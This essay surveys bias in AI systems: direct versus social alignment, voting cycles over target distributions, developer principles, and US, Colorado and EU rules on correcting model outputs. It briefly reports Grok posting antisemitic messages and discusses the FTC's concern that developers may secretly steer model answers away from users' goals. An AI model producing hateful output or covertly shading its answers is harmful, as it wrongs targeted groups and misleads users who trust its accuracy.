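In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment, which people often conflate when they say an AI system should do what "we" want. A system is directly aligned if it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organisation running it. It is socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

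In one example, Ted builds a system to screen résumés and removes race from the data to avoid racial bias. The system infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. If Ted had cared only about copying past hiring decisions, the same system would have met his goal. It would still have been a failure of social alignment, because it would have harmed the rejected applicants for Ted's benefit.

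To serve society, a developer needs to know what society prefers, and there may be no consistent answer. Take the occupation in which writers use "she" 90 per cent of the time and women hold 80 per cent of the posts, and suppose the public divides into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% (match the text) | 80% (match the workforce) | 50% (equal shares) |
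| B | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| C | 50% | 90% | 80% |

Group C wants equal shares (50 per cent), but would rather leave the model at 90 per cent than have a developer endorse today's workforce figure, 80 per cent, as the standard. Two-thirds of the public then prefer 90 over 80, two-thirds prefer 80 over 50, and two-thirds prefer 50 over 90, so whichever target the developer picks, a majority wants a different one. If group C instead preferred whichever figure was closer to 50, a majority would prefer the workforce figure to each of the others.

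The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles in 1785. Kenneth Arrow later proved that no voting method that meets a few modest conditions can always avoid them, unless one person decides everything. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a weaker standard, calling a system socially aligned if it never contradicts a ranking on which society generally agrees. For example, they think society generally agrees that it is better not to discriminate actively against minorities. By the same reasoning, a hiring system should not reject a qualified man because most nurses are women. But society has no comparable agreement on how many nurses in bedtime stories should be men.

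Korinek and Balwit see two possibilities when people disagree. People may agree to let one another decide for themselves, as they do with the design of most products, or the conflict may persist until some political process resolves it. Korinek and Balwit also warn that an altruist who misjudges what society wants becomes a dictator. This risk grows with the number of users, because larger groups usually agree on less.

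### Who may demand a correction

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* examines the choice from the critic's side. People who call an algorithm biased usually mean that somebody must fix it, restrict it or compensate the people it harmed. The paper argues that lawmakers, activists and people who write official guidelines may make such a demand only if nobody could reasonably reject it, because otherwise they are imposing their views on others. A disagreement counts as reasonable only if it would persist when both sides reasoned flawlessly, had equally good evidence and were adequately motivated by morality.

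The paper's main example is an algorithm that screens for diabetic eye disease. Human graders catch 90 per cent of serious cases. The algorithm catches 97 per cent in one ethnic group and 100 per cent in everyone else. A strict egalitarian would object to the new gap, but someone who thinks justice requires only adequate care for all would not. The paper concludes that critics should not impose the label "biased" on this algorithm. If it caught only 89 per cent of serious cases in that group, it would fall below the existing standard of care, and using it on that group would be unjust under every theory of justice the paper considers.

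According to the paper, it is also not always wrong to add to an unjust inequality. Taylor Swift's concerts may widen the gap between performers who benefit from prejudice and those who suffer from it, but it is hard to believe she does wrong by selling tickets. Similarly, a hospital that adopts the better screening algorithm may widen a gap in referrals that began with workplace discrimination, but a diagnostic tool cannot be expected to end that discrimination.

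Critics can reply that this test favours whoever already controls the algorithm, because the least demanding view prevails when reasonable people disagree. A patient who could reasonably object to the gap then has to accept it. The test also defines bias as a difference in predictive accuracy between groups, so it does not cover a skew among invented nurses, about whom there is nothing to predict. It still leaves a company free to decide that its own model is too biased to release.

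### What developers have published

OpenAI named something close to a target distribution in July 2022. It said its image generator DALL·E 2 would show people who better reflected the diversity of the world's population when a prompt such as "firefighter" didn't specify race or sex. The system card for DALL·E 3, a 2023 document on that model's risks, reported that the model still tended to show people who looked white, female and young.

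Rules for chat models are more general. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to take an objective point of view by default and to apply consistent standards to similar cases. Anthropic asks its Claude models for calibrated honesty and even-handedness on political subjects in the constitution it published in January 2026, which also lists equal and fair treatment among the values to weigh. Google's 2025 AI principles include a commitment to avoid unfair bias.

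xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says that its Grok models should seek the truth. In July 2025 its published instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages.

None of these commitments sets a share of women for the nurses in a model's stories.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2022), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted "endless political battles" over which biases models should display, and thought that providers would "shapeshift" a single model to suit each market. The battles have come, but there is less evidence of shapeshifting. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. This adapted a model for another market, but Perplexity was not the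 model's original provider, and the change concerned political censorship rather than stereotypes about jobs.

### Rules made for AI

As of December 2026, American and European authorities had adopted or proposed rules that pull in different directions:

| Rule | Main demand | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US order on federal purchasing, July 2025 | Accurate answers to factual questions, and no hidden ideological judgements | In force |
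| US Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Outputs that serve the user's goals, unless the company clearly says otherwise | Still a proposal at the end of August 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Reasonable care to prevent discriminatory outcomes | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Disclosure, record-keeping and rights for the people judged | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
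| Article 10 of the EU's AI Act | Representative data, and correction of biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination | Not yet applicable |

The White House's purchasing order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, much as Gemini did with German soldiers.

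The order's truthfulness requirement fits historical pictures but does not obviously apply to a story about a nurse. Its neutrality requirement might apply if a developer deliberately made half of the nurses men to correct a surplus of women. Read literally, that requirement would not cover the surplus itself if it emerged in post-training without anyone intending it. The developer could probably still make the correction by disclosing it, since the order lets vendors meet the neutrality requirement by publishing their instructions, specifications or test results.

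Supporters can defend the order as a customer's decision about what to buy. On that view, the government is an operator seeking direct alignment, and the order says that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". In December 2025, the government's budget office issued guidance for implementing the order. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Digital Policy Alert lists it as due to lapse in December 2027.

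Another order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), went beyond purchasing. It claimed that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce "false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

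### When a correction counts as deception

The FTC (2026) responded in July with a proposed policy statement, which its commissioners approved for public comment by two votes to none. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's argument that AI companies have led consumers to expect systems that pursue the user's own objectives. A company that secretly steers answers towards another objective may therefore be deceiving consumers, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The FTC's example is a developer who alters answers to factual questions to correct what they see as historical injustices. Ordinary errors caused by the limits of the technology do not count as deception.

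The proposal does not ban correction. A company can avoid deceiving people by telling them its model's target, though a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough. According to Spencer Fane, a law firm, the FTC also accepts that systems balance several goals and that users may ask for inaccurate output in creative work. The firm says the FTC also cites data suggesting that, more than 90 per cent of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. This is the best argument for the proposal, because few users would discover that a model had changed 80 per cent to 50.

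Many critics reject the FTC's starting point. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of assuming that any attempt to remove bias makes a system less accurate. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue against treating a pretrained model's output as the truth and later training as a departure from it. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) calls the removal of unlawful bias "a Feature, not a Bug", though it agrees that consumers value accuracy.

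The critics are right that correcting a bias often makes a model more accurate, as when its training text exaggerates women's share of a job or a prejudiced assessor has labelled qualified women as unqualified. But the FTC's concern is sound when the data are accurate and a developer hides that the model's outputs depart from them.

Commentators also disagree about who should judge. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Arnold & Porter expect companies to argue that terms such as "objectivity" are too vague to enforce and that choosing a model's outputs is protected speech. The FTC would probably answer that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

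### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado's 2024 Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026, xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing it, mainly on free-speech grounds (Alston & Bird, 2026). The US Justice Department then asked to join the case and argued that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, weeks before the Act was due to take effect.

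Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. The law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. xAI's lawsuit could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Companies still bear some responsibility for discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the law voids contract clauses that would protect a party from the cost of its own discriminatory use of such tools.

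EPIC, a privacy group, considers the provisions Colorado removed important safeguards. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the December 2025 order, distinguishes protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". By that distinction, the new law's disclosure rules should be less objectionable than the duty they replaced. The FTC still names Colorado in its proposal. Arnold & Porter explain that this is because the new law may leave AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers, which could pressure the companies to alter outputs.

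The EU has kept a legal duty to correct bias. Once Article 10 of its AI Act applies, developers of high-risk systems, including many that screen job applicants, will have to use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They will also have to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The Act permits them to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct such biases and safeguards are in place. Supporters of this permission can argue that nobody can measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which, though opponents can answer that people who fear discrimination have good reason not to want their ethnicity recorded.

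The Act does not define "bias", so it leaves unclear how far the duty extends to data that are accurate but reflect past injustice.

### Where the demands collide

In the earlier example, calibrated scores led an employer to accept 80 per cent of qualified men but only 50 per cent of qualified women. If a prejudiced assessor caused the gap by mislabelling women, the developer could correct the labels under any rule in the table. If the gap reflects a real difference in the strength of applications, the developer can narrow it only by making the scores less accurate or by treating men and women differently.

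Colorado's original Act might have pushed the developer to narrow the gap, and the FTC's proposal would require the developer to tell the employer. A developer could do both, and the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that criticises the FTC's proposal, knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey both state and federal law. Arnold & Porter note that the FTC could still argue that a state law obstructs the purpose of federal law by making hidden changes more likely.

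Disclosing a correction does not remove its conflict with equal treatment. Since 1991 the US Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex. An employer who openly raised women's scores to equalise acceptance rates could therefore satisfy the FTC and still break the law. The developer would have to look for a different test that predicts performance equally well with a smaller gap between men and women, and such a test may not exist.

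Stories are much less regulated. Colorado's new law and Article 10 mainly concern systems used to make decisions about real people, and the FTC's proposal allows for creative work. The developer still decides what share of a model's fictional nurses are women, unless a federal agency is buying the model or the user has asked for something specific.
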